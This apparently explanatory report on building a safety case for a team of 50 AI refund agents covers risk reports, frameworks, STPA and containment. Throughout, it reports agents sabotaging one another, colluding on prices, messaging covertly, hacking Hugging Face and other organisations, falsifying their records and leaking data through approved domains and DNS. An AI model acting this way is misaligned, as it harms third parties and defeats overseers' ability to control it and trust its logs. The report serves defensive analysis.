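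The point about timing is good, although Habli led the work on the BIG argument and so has a rival method to promote. Even if it buys its base model, the refund company can start writing its case before it decides which permissions to give the helpers, while the design is still easy to change if it finds a hazard.

Anthropic's 186-page *Risk Report* (August 2026) is a reasonable test of the charge. It has a similar purpose to a safety case, though Anthropic does not call it one. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) recommends that developers make "a strong argument" that catastrophic risks are low, because nobody can yet specify in advance which tests would settle the matter. It acknowledges that people may disagree about which arguments are strong.

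In the report, Anthropic first assesses the risk of misalignment, which roughly means that a model acts unethically or against its developer's intentions, for example by sabotaging safety research. Anthropic supports its conclusion with eight claims, several of which it breaks into sub-claims, and expresses its confidence in words such as "very unlikely" or "somewhat likely". The first claim is that its models are unlikely to be good at deliberately evading oversight. Anthropic acknowledges that much of the rest depends on this claim, since seeing no sabotage is reassuring only if sabotage would be visible. It also lists four limitations, including that its models may recognise tests more often than it believes.

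One of its arguments is that a model attempting reversible harm would probably have to try several times. Some attempts would happen where Anthropic is monitoring, so it would catch at least one, and staff could then step in. If a model made ten independent attempts and each had a 40% chance of being caught, the chance of catching at least one would be about 99.4%. If all ten exploited the same blind spot, the chance would be little better than for a single attempt. Anthropic treats irreversible harm separately, and the refund company should too, because the argument covers repeated overpayments but not a leak of the whole customer database, which can happen in a single message.

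So the charge is mostly unfair to this report's argument. Anthropic explains its reasoning clearly enough for outsiders to challenge it, examines how it trained the models, and discloses mistakes. Zvi Mowshowitz, a blogger who went through the report claim by claim in *Anthropic Risk Report*, lists among these mistakes a case of unmonitored agents with unrestricted access to sensitive resources. He is nonetheless sceptical of several claims. Anthropic considers eight pathways to catastrophe and argues that they cover the danger sufficiently. Mowshowitz replies that dealing with eight dangers it had already thought about shows little about how it would cope with an unexpected one. Anthropic had also failed to notice that models in an evaluation had unintended internet access and had hacked real websites, until events at OpenAI prompted it to review old records.

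Outside review is the weaker part. METR (2026), an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, reviewed one section of the previous report, from February. That section covered AI automating research and development, and Anthropic had rated the catastrophic risk as very low. METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* concluded that the report did not adequately support this rating, which does not mean that METR found the risk to be high. METR expected Anthropic to revise the public version, so the criticism seems to have had some effect.

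Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the August report for their *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, which they describe as "relatively lightweight". Anthropic could have vetoed publication, but it removed nothing, and the reviewers kept their conclusions. Since April 2026, a trust that helps govern the company has also been able to request an external review (Anthropic, 2026, policy log), but by Mowshowitz's account it had not done so for this report. None of these reviewers could stop a model from going into service, whereas Britain's offshore regulator could stop an oil platform.

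The report would also be of little use to the refund company, even if all its claims were true. It is about catastrophes, and its misalignment section excludes honest mistakes and sloppy work, which are probably the main causes of wrongful refunds.

### Government frameworks and standards

The Australian report by Reid and colleagues is the most relevant to the refund company's problem because it is about agents that interact. It examines four practices that become harder with several agents, and each applies fairly directly to the refund team.

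Attribution means tracing an outcome to the agents and people who caused it. If two helpers split an overpayment on one request, neither helper's log will show a breach of the $500 limit, so the company needs records that link the two payments. Authorisation means every agent acts within a mandate someone has given it. When the lead hands work to a helper, the helper should generally receive only some of the lead's permissions.

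Oversight means that the people responsible can see what the agents are doing, understand it and intervene. Checking each of the refund team's 200,000 daily actions for ten seconds would take about 556 hours, a day's work for roughly 70 people on eight-hour shifts. Reid and colleagues conclude that oversight has to shift towards automatic limits. Evaluation, the last practice, means establishing that the system is fit for its purpose before launch and for as long as it runs. Reid and colleagues set no pass mark for any of the four practices.

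Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority published its Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI in January 2026. Reid and colleagues recommend it as guidance on governing single agents. Companies that follow it assess and limit the risks before launch, make named people accountable, put technical controls in place, and help users act responsibly. The framework recommends giving agents only the access they need, requiring human approval at important points, testing agents both alone and together, and rolling them out gradually. Compliance is voluntary, and each company decides how well its agents must do in the tests.

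The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has treated AI agents mainly as a security problem. In January 2025 it published work on testing whether attackers can hijack an agent, which measures the share of attacks that succeed. Later that year it proposed adapting its catalogue of security controls for organisations that use one agent or several. It then asked companies for advice.

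In its reply, Anthropic (2026) argued that NIST's guidance assumes harm comes from an outside attacker or from a person misusing the system. NIST's guide to handling security incidents gives seven examples, all beginning with "an attacker". Anthropic gave the counterexample of an agent that has no access to the company's personnel system but works out people's salaries from budgets and offer letters it is allowed to read. This exposes private information without an attack or a broken access rule. A refund helper could do the same with order histories. Anthropic sells agents and also warned against overly prescriptive rules, so it isn't neutral, but the example is convincing. Anthropic also said there was no agreed way to measure how secure an agent is.

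The European Union's AI Act is the only one of these frameworks with the force of law. Providers of the most powerful general-purpose models must evaluate them (including with adversarial tests), reduce any risks to society at large, and report serious incidents. Companies that deploy a "high-risk" system will have to follow the provider's instructions, assign competent people to oversee it, monitor it, keep its logs for at least six months, and suspend it if it becomes dangerous. The deployers' duties do not apply until December 2027 at the earliest. Even then, they probably won't cover the refund team, because the Act's list of high-risk uses includes hiring and credit scoring but not refunds. The refund company's main duty under the Act would be to make sure customers know they are dealing with an AI system. Data protection law would matter far more than the Act for Claim B.

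### How the proposals compare

The table shows what each proposal asks for or offers as evidence. For Buhl and colleagues, it describes their sample case.

| Proposal | Containment | Red-teaming | Monitoring | Rollback | Interaction between agents | Independent review |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Buhl and colleagues | Safeguards described in the scope | Report by outsiders | AI flags misuse to staff | None in the sample | None in the sample | Third party reviews the case |
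| Habli and colleagues | System-level controls | Evidence about the base model | System-level control | No separate sub-argument | No separate sub-argument | Audits of the base model |
| *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* | Claims about constraints | Reusable argument | Live data update the case | Pattern for updates and redeployment | No separate pattern | Government or accredited validator |
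| Anthropic's Risk Report | Sandboxes and blocking filters | Tests for misalignment | Automated review of activity | Response after detection | None of the eight claims | METR, with limited access |
| Reid and colleagues | Limited permissions | Part of evaluation | Oversight | Recovery controls | Main subject | Checks on controls, by no set party |
| Singapore's framework | Least necessary access | Testing before launch | Continuous | Ability to take agents offline | Test agents together | Voluntary |
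| NIST's work | General access controls | Hijacking tests | Aimed at attackers | Recovery from security incidents | Controls proposed in 2025 | Voluntary |
| EU AI Act | Cybersecurity duties | For the most powerful models | For high-risk systems | Stop or suspend high-risk systems | No separate duty | For some high-risk systems |

Interaction between agents is the topic covered least, and five of the eight proposals contain nothing specific about it. On rollback, a company should be able to stop its agents under several proposals, but stopping the refund team would not bring back money it had already paid out.

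Measurable thresholds are scarce too. Only Buhl and colleagues put a number on acceptable harm, and they offer it as an illustration. Lee and colleagues provide a pattern for arguing that a risk is below a threshold, but the user has to supply the threshold. Anthropic's policy has some numbers for when a model needs stronger precautions, for instance when it could replace all the company's researchers at no more than five times the cost, but it rates risk in words such as "low". The EU Act presumes that a model belongs in its strictest category if training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. This threshold determines who has to comply, not whether the model is safe. The Act will also require providers of high-risk systems to declare the systems' accuracy, but it sets no general minimum. The Australian and Singaporean frameworks list practices and let the company set the standard.

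The refund company therefore has to choose its own numbers, and these proposals would not stop it from choosing lax ones. It could set Claim A at 1 in 200 requests, accept 50 wrongful refunds a day, and still document every practice in the table.

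## Listing the ways a group of agents can fail

Before the refund company can gather evidence, it needs a list of what could go wrong, because its testers won't look for a failure that nobody has thought of. Engineers have standard methods for making such lists, but the older ones mostly trace accidents to broken parts. Those methods work better for pumps and valves than for a group of 50 agents, which can pay a customer twice even when every agent follows its instructions.

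### Fault trees

A fault tree is a diagram that traces one unwanted event back to its causes. NASA's *Fault Tree Handbook with Aerospace Applications* (2002) describes how to build one. The analyst lists what could directly cause the event and joins these causes with "or" if any one is enough, or with "and" if all must happen together. The analyst then does the same for each cause until reaching basic events, such as a valve sticking. The main result is a list of "minimal cut sets", the smallest combinations of basic events that cause the unwanted event.

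Suppose the refund company has a second agent check every payment. A wrongful refund then has two main cut sets: either a helper approves a wrongful refund and the checker misses it, or the payment service sends the wrong amount. Say the helper makes such a mistake on 1 request in 100, the checker misses 1 mistake in 20, and the payment service errs on 1 request in 100,000. The total is roughly 0.01 × 0.05 + 0.00001, or 51 wrongful refunds in 100,000 requests. That is about half the limit in Claim A (1 in 1,000), and 98% of it comes from the agents, so a more reliable payment service would barely reduce it.

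A fault tree includes only the causes that the analyst considers realistic. An analyst could add "two helpers each pay the same request", but is unlikely to think of it by asking which part broke, since neither helper has broken. This is partly why Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues (2026) decided against fault trees when they analysed AI coding agents in *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk*. They add that a fault tree assumes a clear triggering event, whereas people might lose control of agents gradually.

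### Running STPA on the refund team

System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), invented by Nancy Leveson, the critic of safety cases, is a method for finding accidents that can happen even when every part works. *STPA Handbook* (Leveson and Thomas, 2018) gives the example of car ferries in Washington State. A rental company had fitted its cars with an anti-theft device that disabled a car if it moved with the engine off. When the ferries moved, the devices worked as intended and disabled the cars, which brought the ferry system to a standstill until enough tow trucks arrived.

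An analyst using STPA begins by listing the losses that the company and its customers would find unacceptable, and then the hazards that could lead to them. A hazard here is a state of the whole system that would cause a loss in the worst circumstances. Leveson and Thomas recommend having no more than about seven to ten, and leaving individual parts out of them. "A helper misreads a receipt" is therefore a cause, not a hazard. Four hazards are enough for the refund team:

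- **H1:** The team pays out money that the refund policy does not allow.
- **H2:** Customer data reaches someone who has no right to see it.
- **H3:** Customers with valid requests do not get their refunds.
- **H4:** Staff cannot stop the team or find out what it did.

H1 and H2 correspond to Claims A and B, while H3 covers a team that satisfies Claim A by refusing everyone.

The second step is to draw who controls what and what information each controller gets back. Staff instruct the lead, the lead assigns requests to helpers, and the helpers send commands to the payment service and the customer database. The drawing can immediately reveal gaps, such as a lead whose only information about a payment is the helper's report. If a helper pays and is slow to report, the lead may treat it as stalled and give the request to a second helper, which pays again. Giving the lead access to the payment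 service's own records fixes this.

The third step is to ask when each command would be harmful. Leveson and Thomas distinguish four possibilities, which are the columns of this table. Each cell describes a situation in which the command, or its absence, leads to a hazard.

| Command | Not given | Given | Given too early, too late or out of order | Stopped too soon or continued too long |
|---|---|---|---|---|
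| Helper pays a refund | The customer has a valid request (H3) | Another helper has already paid (H1) | The returned item has not arrived yet (H1) | Not applicable, since a payment is a single event |
| Helper opens a customer's record | The decision depends on past purchases (H1, H3) | The record belongs to a different customer (H2) | The helper has already decided (H1, H3) | The record is still in the helper's context when the next customer writes in (H2) |
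| Lead assigns a request | The request sits in the queue (H3) | The helper lacks the access it needs (H3) | The previous helper has not reported yet (H1) | Not applicable |
| Staff pause the team | Wrongful payments are rising (H1) | Customers are waiting for valid refunds (H3) | The money has already gone (H1) | Staff restart the team before fixing the cause (H1) |

According to Leveson and Thomas, these four types provably cover every way a command can be unsafe. The table therefore needs no more columns, but the analyst still has to think of the situations that go in the cells. An analyst who didn't know that helpers keep old records in their context would miss one of the most likely ways for data to leak.

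Timing is especially important with agents because they act quickly. Carlucci and colleagues question whether monitoring with a 30-minute delay can keep up with coding agents. In 30 minutes, the refund team would take about 4,200 actions and handle 208 requests, worth up to $104,000 in total.

### How well STPA works

Leveson and Thomas write that, in every comparison they know of, STPA found all the causes that older methods found and many more. They also say it takes much less time and money. They are promoting their own method, so independent evidence is worth more. In *A Controlled Experiment for the Empirical Evaluation of Safety Analysis Techniques* (Abdulkhaleq and Wagner, 2015), 21 students analyzed train doors, anti-lock brakes and an aircraft collision-avoidance system using fault trees, STPA and a method that catalogues how each component can fail. STPA yielded more distinct software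 safety requirements but took these inexperienced analysts longer.

This modestly supports STPA, because the experiment was small and none of the systems contained a language model. The work on AI so far mainly shows that the method is usable. *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* (Mylius, 2025) applies it to a published sketch of an AI safety case and concludes that it can identify causes that less structured analysis may miss.

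The company can use both methods. *Integrating Fault Tree Analysis with System Theoretic Process Analysis* (Weglian, Riley and Gibson, 2023) found that combining the two showed the most potential for digital control systems. For the refund team, STPA could identify the double payment, and a fault tree could then help estimate how often it would happen.

In the fourth step of STPA, the analyst works out why someone or something would give a harmful command. For a brake controller, the reason might be a faulty sensor. Engineers know much less about why agents behave badly in groups, and most of the direct evidence is very recent.

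### Conflict, miscoordination and collusion in experiments

*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond et al., 2025) sorts group failures into three kinds. In miscoordination, agents share a goal but fail to work together. In conflict, their goals clash. In collusion, they cooperate when they shouldn't. In experiments published in August 2026, Anthropic produced all three in its Claude models.

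The conflict experiment used three copies of one model. Anthropic told each copy to rewrite the same program in a different programming language, and did not mention the other copies. It ran the experiment 120 times per model, for four hours each time. The copies of every model tested quickly assumed that the others were obstructing them on purpose, and began to sabotage one another. Agents disabled one another's accounts and planted programs that kept shutting down their rivals' work.

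Newer models were better at ending the conflict. With Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6, most runs either ended with one agent forcing the others out or were never settled. With the newer Mythos 5, 98% of runs ended in a truce. This is only partly reassuring, because the Mythos models often locked the other agents out before making peace. In several Mythos 5 runs, the agents held a contest to see whose version ran best, and the losers gave up on what their users had asked for.

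The refund company could create a similar conflict by telling some helpers to keep payouts low and others to settle complaints quickly. If the helpers can't control one another's accounts, the sabotage should be milder, but one helper might keep reopening cases that another has closed.

To test whether agents pool what they know, Anthropic gave groups of four a choice between two options, such as two candidates for a job. The facts that all four agents shared favored the wrong option, and the decisive facts were spread among individual agents. In 400 trials per model, groups of Mythos 5 agents chose correctly about 85% of the time. Groups of the other models chose correctly 17% to 36% of the time, which is worse than the 50% expected from guessing. A single agent with all the facts was right nearly every time.

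Splitting access to customer data among the refund team's agents makes a leak less likely, but the agents then have to pool their facts to reach a good decision. If one agent sees that the parcel arrived and the other three see only a convincing complaint, the team may well pay the refund.

Telling the helpers to trust one another more would not be a good solution, because it would help them pool facts but also make them easier to mislead. More suspicion would have the opposite effects. In another experiment, an agent made decisions from the reports of four sources, one of which sometimes lied. As the lies became more frequent, Mythos 5 stayed near 85% accuracy, but the Sonnet models fell to 62%.

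Copies of one model also tend to make the same choice. When 30 agents started work on a game at the same time, 18 of them gave their branch of the code the same name. That is harmless, but the same tendency can overwhelm a shared system. Anthropic asked agents to manage jobs on a system with limited capacity and gave them no other way to coordinate. They flooded it with automated job requests. In one run they made 2.4 million, and the system accepted 117. If the payment service slowed down, all 49 helpers might start resending their payments, and some customers could receive two payments.

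Agents can also collude. Anthropic had three to eight agents sell goods in a simulated market, each trying to maximise its own profit. When the agents had a private channel, they explicitly agreed on minimum prices by the third round. Without direct communication, they still matched one another's prices to the penny by watching the public listings. *Emergent Social Intelligence Risks in Generative Multi-Agent Systems* (Huang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) likewise found that sellers drifted into keeping prices high. Warning the agents not to collude often didn't stop them when collusion was still profitable.

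A refund helper and its checker could drift into a similar arrangement if the company rewarded both for speed. The checker would approve almost everything, without the two needing to exchange messages about it. Nobody seems to have shown this happening in a refund team, so it belongs on the list as a possibility to test.

Newer models have improved, but unevenly. In a test where up to 80 agents built a game together, the older models' code changes often conflicted, and the agents abandoned many of them. Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview avoided this mostly by rarely working on the same files. Only Sonnet 5 shared files and still got most of its work accepted. Putting one agent in charge made little difference, so the refund company shouldn't assume that a lead agent solves these problems. The experiments are artificial and cover only Claude models from August 2026 or earlier. They are good evidence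 that these failures can happen, but they don't show how often the company's own team of agents would fail.

### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, hundreds of OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, during what was supposed to be a test. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) gives an outside account. Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI for the investigation.

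The agents were taking ExploitGym, a hacking test in which each task was to break into a program using one particular weakness. The ExploitGym paper estimates that about 30% to 40% of the target programs cannot be broken into that way, which means many agents had been given a task they could not complete. OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents from July 7, and some ran for days.

OpenAI intended the agents to be isolated, but they all installed software from the same internal package repository, which did not keep its users' activity separate. Agents used it to exchange messages in June. After the agents' heavy use caused an outage on July 4, OpenAI investigated and switched to a fresh copy, which erased the messages. By the evening of July 8, agents had found ways to communicate through the new copy too.

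The main message board began when one agent with an impossible task asked for help. Within three hours, 53 agents had posted more than 1,000 messages. By July 13, about 1,200 agents had posted over 70,000 messages and files. They shared ways to cheat, handed out assignments and developed rules for using shared tools. One major organiser sent roughly 10% of all assignments while it was active. Some agents risked failing their own tasks to gather information for the group.

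The agents soon worked out how to produce the answers, but they believed an automated scorer would read their records and disqualify them for cheating. OpenAI was not running any such check, so they could have submitted the answers and received full marks. Instead, they attacked Hugging Face, mainly to find out how the scorer worked.

Agents found a way into Hugging Face's servers on July 10, and by the next afternoon they were running their own commands there. About 700 agents took part, including over 90% of the 533 already established on the board. They recognised that the attack was outside their task and unethical, but thought it would help the group. They reached private databases and code before a large share of them stopped running early on July 12, for reasons the investigators could not determine. Hugging Face shut out the rest on July 13.

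Some agents also falsified the records of their own actions. The investigators found this in at least 96 of about 1,300 transcripts, or roughly 7%. All the examples they saw were small tests, and the agents' stated aim was to fool the scorer, not people. This still matters a great deal for a deployment case, because the company would use the same kind of record to show that its agents had behaved properly.

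METR is open about the limits of the investigation:

- **Scope:** It did not cover the agents' later break-in to OpenAI's own systems, whether the behaviour was part of a wider pattern, or how well OpenAI's safeguards worked.
- **Missing data:** The transcripts captured a little over 90% of the agents' activity on the board, and most had small gaps.
- **Undetected falsification:** The investigators looked for subtler tampering and found none, but could not rule it out.
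- **AI analysis:** There was far too much material to read, so they relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack. It made mistakes, tended to adopt the viewpoint of the agents it was reviewing, and might have lied without being caught.
- **Independence:** METR took no payment but accepted free use of OpenAI's models, worth about $400,000. OpenAI could remove non-public information, although the investigators say that it removed nothing else important to their conclusions beyond what they disclose.

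About 95% of the attackers were copies of a research model that OpenAI never meant to release, and the rest were copies of GPT-5.6 Sol with its hacking filters switched off. The agents were also working on hacking tasks, and there were an enormous number of them. The attack therefore doesn't show that 50 refund agents are likely to hack another company.

The circumstances that led to the message board are more ordinary. A refund agent might be told to close a request within ten minutes but lack the delivery record it needs. If all the agents can write in the same case notes, it could ask the others how they get around the problem, and one workaround could spread to the whole team. The company's diagram of who controls what should therefore include every service that two agents share, even if nobody intended it for communication.

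Agents may also be too obedient. In *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents*, Anderson reports that OpenAI thinks training played an important part. It had trained agents to work under a coordinating agent, which may have made them too ready to defer to other agents. A model trained that way would be a natural choice for the refund team, where helpers take orders from a lead. Anderson also notes that copies of Anthropic's Mythos 5 coordinated without permission during tests by the UK's AI Security Institute, so the problem is probably not limited to OpenAI.

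### Checking the list against known failures

An analyst can compare a draft list with published catalogues of failures, such as MAST (Cemri and colleagues, 2025). According to *The Six Sigma Agent* (2026), Cemri and colleagues labelled more than 1,600 records of agents at work in seven multi-agent frameworks and identified 14 types of failure in three groups: poor system design, breakdowns between agents, and inadequate checking. *Think Locally, Explain Globally* (2026) lists types such as repeating steps, failing to ask for clarification, withholding information and approving faulty work.

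*Silent Failure in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) puts the three groups' shares at about 42%, 37% and 21%, citing a smaller set of just over 200 records. The largest group includes ambiguous instructions and badly defined roles, which are the fault of whoever set up the system. The refund company should therefore list its own instructions as a source of hazards. Cemri and colleagues also concluded that better base models alone would not remove all these failures. Anthropic's results so far are consistent with that, since even groups of Mythos 5 agents did worse than one agent with all the facts.

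Huang and colleagues tested 15 group risks in simulations. The majority could override an expert, and agents dropped plans that met the required standards when an apparent authority preferred something else. Agents with fixed roles followed clear instructions well and adapted to very vague ones, but did worst with moderately ambiguous instructions, which were complete enough to get in the way of adapting. A refund policy that covers most cases in detail and the rest only briefly could cause the same problem.

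These catalogues miss some failures because of how researchers compiled them. *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) draws only on group discussions that ended in a wrong answer, so it would miss an agent that ignored a warning and happened to be right, even though the same habit could cause a serious error the next time. The paper also cautions that people could use its catalogue to make an unreliable system look trustworthy by adding superficial monitoring.

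### The hazards the case must answer

The table combines the STPA results with the experiments and the incident. Each row describes a path by which the refund team could reach one of the four hazards, and the case has to include a reason why that path is impossible, rare enough or tolerable.

| What could happen | Hazard | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| The lead reassigns a request too early and two helpers pay it | H1 | STPA |
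| A helper carries one customer's data into another's conversation | H2 | STPA |
| Staff find out about a problem too late to stop the losses | H1, H4 | STPA; Carlucci and colleagues |
| Helpers with clashing instructions undo each other's decisions | H1, H3 | Anthropic's conflict experiment |
| The group overlooks a fact that only one helper has | H1, H3 | Anthropic's 400 trials per model |
| One trick or misunderstanding works on every helper | H1, H2 | Identical choices in Anthropic's experiments |
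| All the helpers resend payments during a slowdown | H1, H3 | The flood of 2.4 million job requests |
| The checker drifts into approving almost everything | H1 | Price collusion, by analogy |
| Helpers obey another agent against the refund policy | H1, H2 | Huang and colleagues; METR |
| Agents exchange messages through a service nobody is watching | H2, H4 | METR |
| A helper with an impossible task cheats on its performance target | H1, H4 | METR |
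| Agents falsify the records of what they did | H4 | METR |

Some rows have stronger evidence than others. Agents in the July incident did exchange hidden messages and falsify records, though in a very different setting. The lenient checker is a guess based on a pricing game. No experiment here demonstrates the double payment, but the company might reasonably start with it because it is easy to test and would cost money immediately.

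Every row also needs a named owner and a deadline, or people may neglect it as they neglected the Nimrod's fire risk.

The company can't prove that its list is complete. Carlucci and colleagues acknowledge that different analysts applying STPA to the same material would plausibly find different hazards. The company can use that disagreement to estimate how many hazards it has missed. Suppose two people work separately, and one finds 20 hazards while the other finds 15, with 10 on both lists. The second person found half of the first person's hazards, so a rough guess is that the second person's 15 are half of all the hazards, or 30 in total. Together the two people found 25, so about five are probably still missing.

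This estimate is too low if both people tend to notice the same things. Pairing an engineer with someone who handles disputed refunds today would help, since they are likely to notice different problems. Mylius suggests that language models could do more of the analysis, which would make it cheaper to repeat after every change. But two copies of one model would be a poor choice for this comparison, because they would probably produce very similar lists and the company would conclude that it had missed almost nothing.

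## Showing that the agents are contained

Some hazards on the refund company's list can happen only if the agents can reach something they shouldn't. For example, a helper can send customer records to a stranger only if there is a route between them. The company can't be sure that none of its 50 agents will ever try, but it can close the routes and test that they stay closed. This is containment, and it is probably the best evidence the company can get for Claim B (at most one leak of customer data a year on average).

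Having people approve each risky step is a weaker safeguard. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* (May 2026) reports that users of its coding agent, Claude Code, approved about 93% of permission requests, and paid less attention to each one the more they saw. Anthropic then put the agent in a sandbox that blocks network access and prevents it from changing files outside its project folder, which cut permission requests by 84%.

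### The layers around one agent

A company can put up to seven layers around each agent. Each stops a different kind of failure and needs its own evidence.

| Layer | What it prevents | What shows that it is in place |
|---|---|---|
| Process sandbox | A program the agent runs interferes with others on the same computer | The settings in force and a log of blocked attempts |
| Virtual machine | A program that breaks the sandbox takes over the computer underneath | The machine's configuration and the record of a failed escape attempt |
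| File access | The agent reads or changes files its task doesn't need | A list of shared folders and the rights on each, taken from the running system |
| Credentials kept outside | Someone steals a password or key through the agent | A search of the sandbox that finds no keys |
| Egress control | Data goes to a destination or function nobody approved | The rules, plus failed attempts to get around them |
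| Identity for each agent | One agent acts under another's name | Payment and database logs that name one agent for each action |
| Limited delegation | An agent hands a helper powers it doesn't have itself | A record of every grant, and of requests the system refused |

A process sandbox relies on the operating system to restrict a program. All programs on the computer share the operating system's core, the kernel, so a flaw in the kernel could let a sandboxed program escape. A virtual machine is a simulated computer with its own kernel, so a program that escapes the sandbox inside it would still have to break out of the virtual machine. Anthropic uses a virtual machine for Claude Cowork, its desktop assistant for office work, because most office workers can't judge whether a technical command is safe to approve.

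How much protection a virtual machine adds depends on what is trying to get out. In *Using a VM to Contain an AI Agent*, Schneier (2026) quotes a tester who found that GPT 5.6-Cyber broke out often enough to show that an off-the-shelf virtual machine "is not enough". Anthropic reports that standard isolation software has held up well in its products, but that the code it wrote itself failed. Both reports can be right, since the tester was deliberately trying to get a capable model out and most of Anthropic's users are not. Some isolation software also comes with a mathematical proof, which a company's own code rarely does. The refund company can mostly avoid the problem by not giving its helpers a tool for running code, which leaves them much less to attack the virtual machine with. They don't need one to look up records, check deliveries, pay refunds and reply.

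A settings file shows only what someone intended. The setup guide for Apache Magpie, an open-source framework that can run on Claude Code, has good examples of such files. One fixes the exact versions of the isolation tools, and another lists the sandbox rules, the forbidden actions and the domains the agent may contact. However, the guide sensibly tells users always to install the latest Claude Code to get security fixes quickly, so Claude Code can change while the files stay the same. The refund company should record which version it tested and repeat the test when the version changes.

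Cowork can open a folder as read-only, as read-and-write, or as read-and-write without deletion. A shortcut inside a permitted folder can point outside it, so the software has to work out where the shortcut leads before deciding whether to allow access. Researchers reported three flaws in Claude Code that let a downloaded project run an attacker's code before the user had agreed to trust the folder. Every layer of protection therefore has to be working before the agent opens anything.

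To keep credentials out of an agent's reach, a separate service holds the key and adds it to approved requests. In a February 2026 test, an Anthropic researcher tricked an employee into giving Claude Code a prompt that told it to copy the employee's cloud credentials and send them out. Claude did so in 24 of 25 attempts. The instructions came from its own user, so there was little sign of an attack, but Claude could not have sent credentials it could not reach. This layer protects only the key, so a refund agent that never sees the payment password can still ask the payment service for a wrongful refund.

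### How data left through an approved domain

Egress control usually starts by blocking traffic to every domain not on an approved list. Anthropic learned from an outside report that this was not enough for Cowork. The product has to contact Anthropic's servers to work, so their address was on the list. An attacker could plant a file in the user's folder containing hidden instructions and a key to the attacker's Anthropic account. Claude followed the instructions, read other files in the folder, and uploaded them to that account. The egress software allowed the upload because the destination was on the list.

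Anthropic concluded that approving a domain means approving every function available there. It now runs a filter inside the virtual machine that passes requests to its servers only if they carry that machine's own session token, so an attacker's key no longer works. The refund team has the same weak point because it must contact its model vendor to run. The company needs to allow requests to the model for the next step and block file uploads, even though both go to the same address.

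Data can also leave by routes people forget to list. Green (2026), in *Is sandboxing sufficient to contain rogue agents?*, mentions that OpenAI paused some training in September after an agent reached a remote chatbot through DNS, the system that looks up internet addresses. The egress rules should therefore cover address lookups as well as ordinary web traffic. They should also "fail closed", a term from Awesome Copilot's community guidelines, *Agent Safety*, which means that the system refuses an action if a check breaks down or gives an unclear result.

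Isolating agents also makes them harder to monitor. Many companies run security software that checks the programs on their computers for signs of an attack. Anthropic's business customers found that theirs could not monitor activity inside Cowork's virtual machine, which appeared as a single opaque process. Anthropic lets administrators export event logs afterwards, but acknowledges that this is not the same as live monitoring. The refund company should involve its security staff before it builds the boundary around its agents, and should design that boundary to record everything that crosses it.

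### Identity and delegation

If all 49 helpers log in to the payment service with one shared account, the company can't tell which of them made a payment, and it can't shut one out without shutting out the rest. Anthropic gives each Cowork session its own token with reduced permissions, and can cancel that token without affecting the user's access. The refund company could go further and issue each helper a separate token for each request that expires when the request closes. Whether an agent should have its own identity or act as an extension of its user is still an open question, and Anthropic suspects the answer is a mixture of the two.

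Delegation needs a rule that no agent can hand on a permission it lacks. If P(x) is the set of things agent x may do, then whenever the lead delegates to a helper,

P(helper) ⊆ P(lead)

The symbol ⊆ means that everything in the first set is also in the second. If the helper delegates in turn, the same rule applies, so no chain of delegation can give an agent a power that the lead didn't have. A service outside the agents has to enforce the rule, because an agent under an attacker's influence could ignore it.

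Under this rule, the lead would need permission to pay refunds just so that its helpers could, which would make it the most dangerous agent in the team. The company can avoid this by separating the right to use a permission from the right to assign it. The lead could then choose which helper pays refunds without being able to pay them itself.

The rule also doesn't control totals, since the lead could pass its full $500 limit to each of two helpers on the same request. It doesn't stop individually harmless permissions from combining into a leak either, as in Spera's proof. The company has to check the whole team's permissions as well as each grant.

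### Why the team needs walls inside it

Isolating the team as a whole would not protect its members from one another. If a prompt injection in a customer's email takes over a helper that works alone, the attacker gets whatever that helper can reach, but if the helper can write notes that others read, the attacker may take over all 49. Green reports that OpenAI has shown that models will pass on self-copying prompt injections, although nobody has yet seen one in the wild.

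Any place where one agent can write and another can read is a possible channel:

- **Caches:** In the Hugging Face incident that METR investigated, agents exchanged messages through a service meant for installing software.
- **Repositories:** An agent can leave instructions in a code comment, a file name or the name of a branch.
- **Databases:** A free-text field, such as a case note, can carry a customer's hidden instructions to the next helper.
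- **Memory:** If agents save notes for later sessions, they reload a planted instruction every time they start.

Helpers can also protect the lead. A helper can read a customer's long email and return only a few facts in a fixed format, such as "parcel arrived: no", so that the lead never sees any text an attacker put in the email. This fails if the helper can add free text and the lead trusts it because it came from another agent. Anthropic warns that treating an agent's report as more reliable than the material it is based on gives attackers a new way to attack the system.

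There are 1,225 pairs among 50 agents, so checking pair by pair would take a long time. It is easier to go by resource:

1. **List what each agent can read and write.** Take this from the permissions in the running system, because a design diagram will leave out whatever its author forgot. Include log files, error messages, download caches and job queues.
2. **Find the channels.** Mark every resource that one agent can write to and another can read.
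3. **Follow the chains.** If a helper can write to a log, and the lead reads a daily summary of that log, the helper can reach the lead.
4. **Test the list.** Write a unique, harmless phrase everywhere one agent can write, then search for it everywhere the others can read. If it turns up somewhere unexpected, the list is missing a channel. Anthropic did something similar after its phishing test. Staff had shared the malicious prompt on Slack, which some internal agents read, so they added a marker to see if any agent picked it up.
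5. **Decide what to do with each channel.** The company can remove it, make it one-way, limit it to fixed fields, or keep it and record everything that passes through.

Searching for a phrase won't find every channel. For example, one helper could signal to another by slowing down a shared service. At one bit per second, that signal could carry about 10,800 characters a day, or about 21 customer records if each takes 500 characters. The company may reasonably accept such a channel between two helpers, but not if one of them can also send free text to strangers.

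### The incidents disclosed on July 30

Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) shows the risk of relying on a single barrier. Claude models broke into the systems of three real organisations during hacking exercises built by an outside firm, Irregular. The prompts told the models that they were in a simulation without internet access, but the machines were online because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular.

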